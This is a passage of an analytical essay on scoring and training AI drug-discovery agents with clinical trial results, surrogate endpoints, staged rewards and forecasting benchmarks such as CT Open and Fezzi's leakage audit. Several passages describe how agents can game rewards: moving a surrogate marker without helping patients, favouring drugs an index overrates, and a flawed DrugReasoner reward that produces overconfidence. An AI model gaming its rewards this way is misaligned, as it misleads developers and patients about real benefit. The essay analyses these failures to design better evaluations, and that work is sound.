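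An early signal can provide more results, and provide them sooner. Suppose a blood marker has a correlation of r with a drug's eventual benefit. A difference in benefit between two agents then appears on the marker at only r times its size, so detecting it takes 1/r² times as many programmes, or four times as many at r = 0.5. If ten times as many programmes have marker results as trial results, the marker is still the faster way to compare the agents. This stops working if one agent has learned to move the marker in a way that doesn't help patients.

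### When an early measurement can stand in for the outcome

Doctors and regulators have used surrogate endpoints for decades. These are early measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that take the place of how patients feel, function or survive. A good surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Statisticians usually break this into four conditions:

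1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

In symbols, the fourth condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Two IPF patients could have the same lung capacity after a year, one on a drug and the other on placebo. If lung capacity is a perfect surrogate for survival, knowing who took the drug should not help predict who will live longer. If the drug also damages the liver, knowing who took it does help, so lung capacity is not a perfect surrogate.

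Researchers can almost never prove that the fourth condition holds, because a trial that finds no leftover effect may have been too small to detect one. They can check it only in trials that ran long enough to measure the real outcome. The conditions are therefore hardest to apply to the first drug against a new target, which is where an AI agent's developer would most like an early answer.

### Early signals that failed

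People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Investigators first gave patients the drugs, kept only those whose irregular beats went away, and then randomly assigned about 1,500 of them to placebo or to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had suppressed irregular beats, the surrogate for survival, in every patient compared.

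In a trial of about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, Pfizer's drug torcetrapib changed cholesterol as intended, raising HDL, the "good" kind, by 72% and lowering LDL, the "bad" kind, by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because too many patients were dying. In the final count, 93 patients who took torcetrapib with a statin had died, compared with 59 who took the statin alone. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol readings don't capture, but that may not have been the only problem. Dalcetrapib, a later drug of the same type, raised HDL by about a third and barely affected blood pressure, but it did not prevent heart attacks or strokes.

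Recursion's REC-994, an example closer to current AI work, was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. Researchers used software to compare images of cells and found that the compound made diseased cells look healthier. It then reduced lesions in mice. In September 2024 Recursion reported that a 12-month Phase II trial in 62 patients had met its safety endpoint. Brain scans also suggested that lesions were shrinking at the higher dose, though neither patients nor their doctors had reported an improvement. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, after longer follow-up failed to confirm the trend on the scans. An agent rewarded for the early scans would have held undeserved credit for eight months, even though the results in cells and mice had also been promising.

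Rentosertib's endpoint is also a surrogate. According to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026), the drug's Phase III design mirrors the trial that supported US approval of another IPF drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025. Nerandomilast slowed the loss of lung capacity but had no effect on a combined measure of flare-ups, hospital admissions for breathing problems and deaths. The risk of death was 34% lower at the higher dose, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 59% lower to 8% higher. Rentosertib could therefore meet its endpoint in 2029 without evidence that it helps patients live longer.

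### Combining several signals into one estimate

A single measurement can miss much of what a drug does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. The method needs two datasets. One follows people for long enough to record both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, while the other is a short experiment that records only the short-term measures. A researcher uses the first to learn how to predict the long-term outcome, and then applies that prediction to everyone in the second. The predicted value is the surrogate index, and the estimated long-term effect is

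average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

Suppose that records of IPF patients give this prediction (the numbers are invented):

lung-capacity change after a year, in mL = −150 + (change after 12 weeks, in mL) − 40 × (change in a blood marker of scarring, in standard deviations)

In a 12-week trial, patients on a new drug gain 20 mL on average and their blood marker falls by 0.5, so their index is −150 + 20 + 20 = −110. Patients on placebo lose 40 mL and their marker doesn't change, so their index is −190. The difference of 80 mL is the estimated benefit after a year, and the blood marker accounts for 20 mL of it.

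This estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. The first is that treatment was assigned at random, or as good as random once the researcher allows for known differences between patients. The second is Prentice's fourth condition applied to all the short-term measures together, so that the drug affects the long-term outcome only through them. More measures make this easier to satisfy because, for example, a liver test can pick up harm that a breathing test would miss. The third is that the short-term measures predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. This could fail if the patient records come from before nerandomilast was available and the trial's patients are taking it.

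Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using a year and a half of employment records, they estimated its effect on employment over nine years with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. Early jobs are an obvious way for training to lead to later ones, but drugs can help or harm in many more ways. Any index built from heart-rhythm measurements would have been wrong about the drugs in CAST. Athey and colleagues also derive limits on how wrong the estimate could be if the second assumption fails. A developer who rewards an agent with a surrogate index should use those limits, because the agent will tend to find drugs whose benefits the index overestimates.

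### How waiting changes which diseases attract research

Long trials also discourage companies from starting some projects. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared the number of clinical trials across cancers and stages of disease. Patients with early-stage cancer live longer, so trials that measure their survival take longer, and companies run fewer of them. A company usually files its patent before trials begin, so it loses a year of protected sales for every extra year of testing. Investors' impatience could have the same effect. The bias toward shorter trials was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, which supports a commercial explanation. Budish and colleagues estimated that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of this bias, although that figure depends on assumptions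 about how much the missing research would have achieved.

They also compared cancers by how often regulators accept surrogate endpoints, and Teslo summarises the results in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. About 92% of US approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, against roughly half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. Bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by an estimated 7 to 23%. The comparison suggests that accepting surrogates encourages investment, but blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. Some grow fast enough to resemble the mouse leukaemias used in early drug screening, so companies may also have invested in them because the laboratory tests worked better.

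Outcome-linked rewards for AI agents would create the same bias toward drugs with short trials. If a developer discounts future rewards by 10% a year, a reward due in two years keeps 83% of its value and one due in eight years keeps 47%. A drug with an eight-year wait would then have to be about 1.8 times as valuable as one with a two-year wait to earn the agent the same reward. A fixed deadline for counting results would be worse, because a drug whose trial ended after the deadline would earn the agent nothing. A developer could reduce the bias by comparing agents only on projects with similar waiting times.

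### A reward that arrives in stages

A developer can avoid both waiting for the final result and trusting an early one by giving a provisional reward after each human trial and correcting it later. One way is to estimate the drug's chance of approval at every stage and reward the change:

reward at stage k = (chance of approval after stage k) − (chance of approval before it)

Norstella's success rates give the following rewards for an average drug.

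| Event | Chance of approval afterwards | Reward if it happens | Reward if the drug fails instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters Phase I | 6.7% | – | – |
| Passes Phase I | 14.2% | +7.5 | −6.7 |
| Passes Phase II | 50.6% | +36.4 | −14.2 |
| Passes Phase III | 92% | +41.4 | −50.6 |
| Wins approval | 100% | +8 | −92 |

The rewards total 93.3 for an approved drug. They total −6.7 for a drug that fails, whether in Phase I or Phase III, because the last entry cancels the credit from earlier stages. Under most milestone contracts, by contrast, a company keeps its payment for reaching Phase III even if the drug then fails.

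If the estimates are accurate, the average reward at each stage is zero for ordinary drugs. In Phase I, for example, a drug has a 47% chance of passing, which earns the agent 7.5 points, and a 53% chance of failing, which loses it 6.7. An agent therefore gains on average from putting drugs into trials only if they do better than the estimates. The developer should base the estimates on comparable drugs and set them before each result is known.

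Passing and failing are crude categories, so the developer could update the estimate from the size of the effect. Small trials need a correction first. Suppose the true 12-week effects of new IPF drugs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 40 mL. The standard error of rentosertib's 118.7 mL result is about 64 mL, so the best estimate of the true effect is

118.7 × 40² / (40² + 64²) ≈ 33 mL

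A reward based on 33 mL would have been much less exposed to a disappointing Phase III trial than one based on 118.7 mL. The first Phase III dose in September 2026 should have added little to the reward, because it reflected a company decision and gave no new evidence about the drug.

A developer can easily correct an evaluation score by recalculating it. Correcting the effects of training is harder, because a model that learned from a provisional reward may be retired before the correction arrives, and its successor may have learned from its outputs. The developer should therefore give early rewards less weight in training, especially for surrogates with a poor record, and apply the correction to whichever model is in use when it arrives.

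### More small trials, and how much proof to demand

Staged rewards would work better if more drugs reached people early. Teslo distinguishes large trials that confirm whether a drug works from small ones run mainly to learn how it behaves in the body. Today's drug-discovery models are trained mostly on data from cells and animals, so Teslo argues that they need much more data from small human trials. She is responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who speculated that better AI-designed drugs could cut trials to about a year, though a better drug does not speed up enrolment or shorten the wait for outcomes such as bone fractures.

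Osteoporosis is Teslo's most persuasive example. A rat model predicts human results so well that 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases, yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Those trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to count fractures and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so good prediction was not enough to attract investment. Bone density could serve as a faster surrogate, but the effort to win regulators' acceptance took 12 years, which she blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow process.

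Teslo would speed up early trials by copying Australia, where an ethics committee reviews most of them and the sponsor only notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there can start dosing about twice as fast as in the United States. Insilico chose Australia for rentosertib's first human dose, which fits this account but is weak evidence because it is only one company. Small trials can also be useful when a drug fails. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. A large trial would have shown the same failure later and at far greater cost.

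Small trials cannot measure moderate benefits. In the Phase IIa trial of rentosertib, 12-week changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of about 180 mL. Detecting a benefit of 60 mL with 80% power would take about 140 patients per group, and the trial had 17 or 18. Small trials are better at showing whether a drug reaches its target, what dose people tolerate and whether a biological marker changes at all. They would give a developer good evidence about an agent's molecules but much less about whether it chose the right targets. They also expose people to untested drugs, so the case for running more of them is strongest when the trial can answer a specific question.

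Regulators face a similar choice about later trials. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue that the US Food and Drug Administration should demand evidence in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. A near-copy of an approved biological drug may need no new efficacy trial, because laboratory tests can measure how closely it matches the original. A first drug against an unproven Alzheimer's target needs a full trial, even if a model predicts success with high confidence. They also want regulators to check any model used to support approval against patients' outcomes, not just against other models.

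The principle is sensible, but someone has to estimate the remaining uncertainty, and a company has a strong incentive to underestimate it. CAST's drugs and torcetrapib would both have looked like cases with little uncertainty left. A safer rule would let a surrogate replace a long trial only when earlier drugs that work in the same way have shown that it predicts the outcome. Rentosertib could not qualify under this rule because it is the first TNIK drug to reach patients. If regulators accept lighter evidence for some drugs, approval will become a weaker sign that those drugs work, and a developer should keep the rewards for them provisional until studies after approval confirm the benefit.

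## Scoring agents on forecasts of unfinished trials

A developer can score an agent on its forecasts of other companies' trials without waiting for the agent's own drugs to reach patients. The developer records each forecast before the readout, when a trial's results first become available, and scores it afterwards. Lanier (2026), in *Phase III wins in May span gene therapy, gout, and pancreatic cancer*, reports that the trade publication BioWorld tracked 262 readouts in May 2026 alone, including 81 in Phase II and 83 in Phase III. BioWorld counted only 17 of the Phase III readouts as positive and one as missing its primary endpoint, so many probably don't settle a yes-or-no forecast. Even so, an agent could collect more scored forecasts in a few months than a company collects trial results in decades.

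Two agents can also forecast the same trials, so neither looks better just because it works on easier diseases.

### Measuring a forecast

The AUC is the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the results, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose two agents forecast the same four trials:

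| Trial | Result | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.20 | 0.10 |

There are four ways to pair a success with a failure, and both agents rank three of them correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. Agent Y's forecasts are all half of Agent X's, which doesn't change the ranking but makes them much too low. Agent Y therefore has a worse Brier score, 0.241 compared with 0.165 for Agent X. A company can rely on the AUC if it only wants to know which of two drugs to develop, but it needs probabilities it can trust to decide whether a drug is worth the cost of a trial.

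A forecaster gets the best average Brier score by reporting what it really believes. If the true chance of success is p and the agent says q, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a drug's true chance of success is 0.4 and the agent is scored on the squared gap between its forecast and the outcome, the average penalty is 0.24 for forecasting 0.4 and 0.28 for forecasting 0.6. If the developer used the plain gap instead, the average penalty would be 0.48 for forecasting 0.4 and only 0.40 for forecasting 0, so the agent would learn to forecast certain failure for every drug it considers more likely to fail than succeed.

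A Brier score means little without a comparison. Forecasting a 50% chance of success for every trial gives a score of 0.25. In Phase II, where Norstella reports a 28% success rate, forecasting 28% for every trial gives about 0.20, and an agent has to score below that to show it knows anything about particular drugs.

### CT Open

Forecasting past trials is easy to organise, but a model may have read the results during training or may find them online. CT Open, a public platform that opened in April 2026, deals with this by scoring only forecasts that people submit before any result is public. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, describe the design. It covers randomised drug trials on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and asks three types of question:

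- **Superiority:** does the drug do significantly better than the comparator on a particular measure?
- **Comparative effect:** is one group significantly better than the other, significantly worse, or neither?
- **Endpoint:** does the trial, or at least one group in it, meet a particular endpoint?

Sponsors register their endpoints and patient groups in advance, so software can write these questions before there are any answers.

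The platform runs four rounds a year. Participants in the Summer 2026 round had to submit by 31 May. The organisers then waited three months and kept only the trials whose first public results appeared during that time. They planned to publish the leaderboard in the first week of September, but no results from the round appear to be public as of early December.

The hardest part is establishing that nobody had disclosed a result before the cut-off date. Results can reach official registries years late, and may first appear in a conference abstract or a company's financial report. CT Open starts with more than 10,000 trials and uses a language model with web search to discard those with no results anywhere, which leaves about 2,000. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 then search separately for any result from before the cut-off date. The software also runs several queries through an ordinary search engine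 and searches four databases of papers and preprints. GPT-5 checks whether each document from these two sources describes the same trial and contains results. CT Open excludes a trial if it finds even one result from before the cut-off date.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues checked the surviving trials against Embase, a subscription database that includes conference abstracts, and found no earlier results. They also picked 50 trials at random and spent two to four hours per trial searching for earlier results. They found none for 49 of them. For the other, the lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. The researchers conclude that the search is at least 98% accurate, but with a sample of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to almost 100%, which is still very good for an automated search.

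The published scores come from two benchmarks that the team built retrospectively. Winter 2025 has 605 questions about 314 trials with no public results before 31 January 2025, and Summer 2025 has 857 questions about 240 trials with none before 31 August 2025. The team compared o3-mini, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and two small open-weight models with simple statistical models trained on about 7,300 older trials. The table gives the best balanced accuracy in each group. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each possible answer, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Guessing gives 50% on questions with two possible answers and 33% on questions with three.

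| Question type | Winter: best simple model | Winter: best language model | Summer: best simple model | Summer: best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 75% | 78% | 68% | 63% |
| Superiority | 64% | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| Comparative effect | 79% | 63% | 86% | 93% |

The Winter column leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which scored up to 82% on endpoint questions, because the model's training data ran past the cut-off. Without retrieved evidence, its score fell from 80% in Winter to 58% in Summer. This drop probably reflects harder Summer questions rather than a loss of remembered answers, because GPT-5, whose training data did not run past the cut-off, fell by a similar amount, from 78% to 58%.

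The superiority results deserve the most weight, because more than three-quarters of the questions are of that type. The language models had a clear lead in Winter and almost none in Summer. The comparative-effect results are nearly uninformative. Summer had only 49 of these questions, and the correct answer to 46 of them was "no difference". One of the three possible answers was correct only once, so that question determined a third of the score. Getting it wrong would have cut the best model's score from 93% to 59%.

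These language models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the experiments with extra evidence are more likely to remain relevant. Giving the models about 15 similar completed trials usually helped a little. In early experiments, giving them animal and observational studies consistently made their forecasts worse, which fits the poor record of many discovery metrics. An agent built on o3-mini that did its own web searches had mixed results and cost more than $1,000 to run.

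### Leakage and recall in past trials

Fezzi shows that a test without these precautions can be badly misleading. The audit covers 675 Phase III cancer trials that began after 2015, 75% of which were completed. Four models from 2026 read each trial's design, without its title or registry number, and estimated the probability that the trial would be completed. A gradient-boosted tree, a standard statistical model, also forecast completion for each trial.

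| Forecaster | AUC, full record | AUC without enrolment | Trials named exactly | AUC, 136 trials resolved from December 2025 | AUC, 43 trials resolved from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 69% | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 63% | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.828 | 43% | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.716 | 46% | 0.574 | 0.634 |
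| Statistical tree | 0.716 | 0.556 | – | 0.566 | 0.507 |

Part of the high score on the full record came from leakage, where the forecaster sees information about the answer. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual one. Trials that stop early have usually enrolled fewer people, with a median of 96 patients compared with 296 in completed trials. Fezzi downloaded every past version of each record and found that actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment predicted completion with an AUC of 0.755, better than the tree with all its data. Planned enrolment alone scored 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. Without the enrolment field, the tree lost almost all its skill, while the language models lost little.

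The language models had another advantage because they had memorised information about many of the trials. When Fezzi asked each model to identify trials from their designs alone, Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of them, and the other models did so for 43% to 63%. These numbers cannot be guessed from eligibility criteria. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless, because they answered yes for at least 89% of the trials. Given only the registry number and title, Claude had an AUC of 0.887, nearly as good as with the whole design.

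A common way to check for memory is to see whether a model does worse on trials with recently posted results. Claude did only slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.915 for the oldest of three groups and 0.886 for the newest. This does not rule out memory, because the model could have learned about trials in all three groups. Even in the newest group, every trial had finished collecting its main data before Claude's training cut-off, often long before the sponsor posted the results.

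Fezzi therefore collected 136 more trials whose registry status became final from December 2025 onwards, after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Each model was given the last version of the trial's record from before its status changed, with enrolment left out. Claude's AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.722 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.804). GPT-5.5 also stayed above chance, but the intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek included 0.5. Claude's AUC was 0.156 higher than the statistical tree's, though the interval for that difference just includes zero.

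Claude's training data run to June 2026, and 93 of the 136 trials became final before July, so its score of 0.722 may still partly reflect memory. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should be largest on those 93 trials, but it was 0.01 there and 0.24 on the 43 trials that neither model could have seen. This is good evidence that Claude's advantage isn't mainly memory, although only nine of those 43 trials stopped, so the 0.24 is very uncertain. The newer trials may also be harder to forecast, which would account for some of the fall from 0.899.

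The remaining skill may have little to do with predicting whether drugs work. The label is whether a trial was completed, and most early stops in Fezzi's data had causes other than efficacy or safety. Nine trials stopped after July. The stated reason was an interim analysis of the results for only one of them, and sponsors' decisions, funding, recruitment or drug supply for the others. A model could forecast these stops quite well from information about which companies are short of money.

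The audit also illustrates why a developer needs both scores. On the full record, DeepSeek's AUC was well above chance, but it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from predicting the average completion rate for every trial. A standard statistical correction, fitted on half the trials and applied to the other half, improved the score to 0.148.

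Fezzi used Claude to write analysis code and draft the paper, which is awkward because Claude ranked first. The released data include every reply, though, so others can check the scores. CT Open's simple models also use enrolment, so the same leak could have improved their scores. It probably had little effect, because they relied mostly on the text of the design, the trial's locations and the type of sponsor.

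### Similar past trials and Insilico's benchmark

In *DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the CT Open team tried to train a model to make better use of past trials. The model starts with a finished trial and changes one feature at a time until it matches the trial being predicted. If a 10 mg dose worked in mild disease and the new trial tests 20 mg in severe disease, for example, the model first estimates the result of 20 mg in mild disease, then in severe disease. A small model trained on worked examples of such steps reached 75% weighted accuracy, compared with 63% to 65% for o3-mini.

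The 500 test questions came from finished trials, and each model received another result from the same trial, such as the outcome at a different dose. Nobody has that information about a trial that hasn't reported results, so the test doesn't yet measure forecasting. But the method makes its assumptions visible, so an expert could see which step in a forecast looks wrong.

Insilico Medicine, the developer of the lung drug rentosertib, runs its own trial-forecasting benchmark, ClinBench. BioBenchmarks' *ClinBench Quarterly (Insilico)*, an entry in an online directory, lists 25 tasks that Insilico refreshes every three months. The entry includes a methodology note on the company's site but no journal paper. According to Insilico Medicine's *New "AI GYM for Science" dramatically boosts the biological and chemical intelligence*, the company also uses ClinBench in a commercial training programme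 where models learn to predict Phase II results.

In July 2026 Insilico Medicine began offering a wider set of drug-discovery tests, including clinical development, as a service. It describes the result as an "independent" measure, which is hard to accept when the company writes the test, scores the answers, hosts the leaderboard and sells the training. BioBenchmarks notes in Insilico's favour that the company keeps its own models off its leaderboards. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Insilico still gains if customers' models improve on its test after using its training.

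The definition of success matters as much as who scores the forecasts. Insilico told the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development that inClinico, an earlier forecasting system, was 79% accurate on Phase II trials. It judged success by the trial's endpoints, the company's decision to start Phase III and a brief rise in the share price. A share price reflects investors' expectations as well as the drug's performance. At Norstella's 28% success rate, predicting failure every time would be 72% accurate.

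### Investigators and markets as a comparison

The best human data come from investigators forecasting their own trials. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked lead investigators to estimate the chance that their trial would succeed. The average forecast was 60%, but only 43% of the 104 trials with primary results succeeded. The investigators' AUC was 0.76, so they had a fair idea of which trials were more promising. Their Brier score was 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for every trial, because too many were confident of success.

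The investigators' AUC of 0.76 looks slightly better than Claude's 0.722 on later trials, but they were forecasting the primary outcome, not completion. Their forecasts of whether they would recruit enough patients are closer to Fezzi's question, and those had an AUC of 0.64. The investigators also had inside knowledge of their trials, and only 17% of those invited took part. Neither study compares investigators' forecasts with a language model's on the same trials. There is not yet a sound basis for saying which is better.

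Industry averages are a weaker benchmark than they seem. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports that a language-based model came closer to the result than average success rates from the data company Citeline in 71% of Phase II trials. But those averages had a Brier score of 0.408, far worse than predicting 50% for every trial. Low industry averages can only do that badly if most of the test trials succeeded, so the sample probably had a much higher success rate than Phase II drugs normally do. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular drug could have beaten the averages by giving every drug a higher chance of success.

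Prediction markets could provide a stronger comparison, since traders lose money when they are wrong. The betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket list biotech contracts, according to Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech*. *Prediction markets meet pharma*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that each of Kalshi's new contracts depends on a public document named in advance, such as a registered endpoint or an approval letter. Before trading begins, a company called AppliedXL decides how to interpret the document. Settling the document and its interpretation in advance is a good model for scoring agents too.

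The markets are too new to have much of a record on trials, and their prices may reflect inside information. Kalshi bans trading on it, but Fierce Biotech cites an estimate that US regulators uncover only about 15% of insider trading in ordinary financial markets. Nicholas Zaorsky, a cancer doctor at the Mayo Clinic, raises a more serious objection in Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026): investigators, and sometimes patients, can influence the results that people are betting on. An agent with web access could also copy the market price, so a developer should record the price when the agent submits its forecast and give credit only for improving on it.

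### Choosing well and inventing well

A good forecaster can help a company choose between drugs. Suppose it has two Phase II drugs, each with a 28% chance of success, and an agent with an AUC of 0.72 for whether drugs work. Both drugs would succeed 8% of the time, and exactly one would succeed 40% of the time. The agent's choice therefore succeeds with probability

0.08 + 0.40 × 0.72 ≈ 0.37

That is a large improvement on 28%. But in the remaining 52% of cases both drugs fail, so even a perfect forecaster can't pick one that succeeds. In those cases the company needs a better drug, and a forecasting test doesn't measure whether the agent can invent one.

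Forecasting trials and discovering drugs require only partly overlapping skills. An agent that understands why a target is unlikely to matter in a disease may use that knowledge to find a better target. But it can also forecast well by noticing that the sponsor is inexperienced, the endpoint is easy or a similar drug has already succeeded. In one CT Open run, the agent found useful evidence in a patient's blog about a similar trial, which was sensible to use in a forecast but wouldn't help anyone design a molecule. The tests also include only drugs that some company thought worth trying in people, so they can't measure how well an agent would judge the thousands of unusual molecules it might generate.

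### Sealing choices as well as forecasts

A better test would require agents to make decisions as well as estimate probabilities. An organiser could select drugs in trials that are due to report within two years, and group them by disease and phase. Every agent would get the same documents, including each trial's registry record as it stood when the drugs were selected. For each group, the agent would estimate the probability that each drug will meet its first adequately powered efficacy endpoint, rank the drugs from most to least promising, and decide whether to stop or continue each one at a stated cost.

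The developer seals these answers by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone can later recompute the code to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The file should also record the model version, prompts and tools. Each developer should have one entry, registered by name. Otherwise, a developer could seal 20 files of random guesses about 65 trials and reveal only the best, which would have an AUC of about 0.65, the same as GPT-5.5's on Fezzi's later trials.

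The decisions need their own score because a small forecasting error can be expensive. Suppose Phase III costs $200 million and an approved drug is worth $500 million (both figures are invented). Continuing is then profitable on average only if the chance of approval is above 40%. An agent that forecasts 45% when the true chance is 35% adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score, but it continues a drug that loses $25 million on average. An agent that forecasts 90% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.04 but is still right to continue. At Norstella's rates, continuing every drug that passed Phase II would earn about $53 million per drug, so an agent's stop decisions add value only if it earns more than that.

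Using other companies' drugs also reduces the problem of selective labels. The sponsor runs the trial whatever the agent advises, so the results test the agent's rejections as well as its choices. Drugs that sponsors have already dropped remain untested, so the organiser should choose trials that are already enrolling.

If 28% of trials succeed, about 65 trials are enough to show with 80% power that an agent with an AUC of 0.72 is better than guessing. Distinguishing it from an agent with an AUC of 0.65 takes about 600 trials, assuming the two agents' errors are moderately correlated. At the rate BioWorld reported for early 2026, 600 Phase II readouts would take around a year, or longer if many are unclear. This is still much faster than waiting for hundreds of each agent's own drugs to finish trials.

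The organiser could make the test more like invention by also asking each agent for its own proposals, such as a target nobody has tried in the disease, or a different dose or patient group for a listed drug. The agent would seal these with its other answers, and the organiser would score a proposal if another company later ran a suitable trial. Most proposals would never get a score, and those that did would mostly be ideas that other people had also thought worth testing.

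## Training models on trial results

Developers can use trial results to train models as well as to score them. The simplest way is to reward a model for correctly forecasting trials that have already finished. A developer can also collect forecasts of unfinished trials and reward them when the results arrive. Or the developer can train a predictor on past trials and use its scores to reward an agent's proposals for new drugs or trial designs. This last method trains the agent to make choices, but the reward is based on a predicted trial result rather than an actual one.

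### Rewarding forecasts of finished trials

Babylon Biosciences, a start-up that looks for promising molecules to license, worked with OpenAI to train a model that forecasts whether a drug will miss its primary endpoint. According to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*, the companies trained o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on scientific literature and the findings of 430 trials. A grading program designed by Babylon's drug developers scored each answer, and the scores served as rewards. On a blinded set of studies, the model's AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.84.

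That gain is large and probably not due to chance. If the companies held back a fifth of the trials for testing and half of those succeeded, the 95% interval around 0.84 would run from about 0.75 to 0.93.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. Blinding keeps the trial's result out of the prompt, but o3-mini's earlier training data may have included it. Fezzi found that leading models had memorised details of many past cancer trials. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces correct answers, so on a finished trial it can reward partial recall of a press release as much as sound reasoning about biology. The published account of Babylon's project mentions no cut-off date between training and test trials, no check of what o3-mini had already memorised, and no test set size.

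The companies did not break down the results by phase either. If half the trials were Phase II and half Phase III, with Norstella's success rates, a model given only each trial's phase would have an AUC of 0.64, about the same as o3-mini's before training. Babylon could resolve much of this uncertainty by entering its model in CT Open, the live forecasting test, where Wang and colleagues have already scored o3-mini without the additional training.

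Sacha Schermerhorn, Babylon's chief executive, told Fierce Biotech that a model trained on published research starts out too optimistic, because "every molecule ever published has cured some rodent model". He values training on trial results mainly because it adds the scepticism of experienced drug developers. He also wants to combine trial results with his team's own preferences in the reward. That may suit a company with particular tastes, but the model would learn the team's mistakes along with its expertise.

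*DrugReasoner* (Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Motahharynia and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to classify molecules as approved or unapproved. The dataset had 2,255 molecules of each kind, split 80/10/10 into training, tuning and final test sets. The input for each molecule included computed properties, such as its weight and number of rings, and the same properties for the five most similar approved and five most similar unapproved molecules. The data and model are public, so others can examine the method.

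The "unapproved" molecules were preclinical compounds, not drugs that had failed in trials, so the model learned to distinguish marketed drugs from molecules that had not reached patients. It also had no information about the target or the disease, so it was unlikely to learn why a drug fails in Phase II.

DrugReasoner had an AUC of 0.725 on the test set, about level with a standard statistical method. On 25 drugs from another study its AUC was 0.728, but the 95% interval is about 0.54 to 0.91. Both AUCs equal the average of the model's accuracy on approved and on unapproved molecules, so they evidently come from its yes-or-no verdicts and don't measure how good its confidence scores are.

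The reward for those confidence scores had a serious flaw:

| Stated confidence | Reward if the verdict is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Below 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is 2p for high confidence, 0.5 + 0.5p for moderate confidence, and 1 − p for low confidence. High confidence gives the highest average reward whenever p is above one third. A random guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so the model maximises its expected reward by always stating a confidence of at least 0.7. Its average confidence settled at 0.87, although it was right only about 73% of the time. A reward based on the Brier score would have penalised this overconfidence.

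Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues took one useful precaution against leakage by leaving out the text codes that chemists use for molecular structures, because Llama might have recognised famous drugs from them. But they divided the molecules at random, not by date or chemical family, so close relatives of a test molecule could be in the training set. A stricter test would be to train the model on older drugs and score it on later ones.

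### Rewarding forecasts when the result arrives

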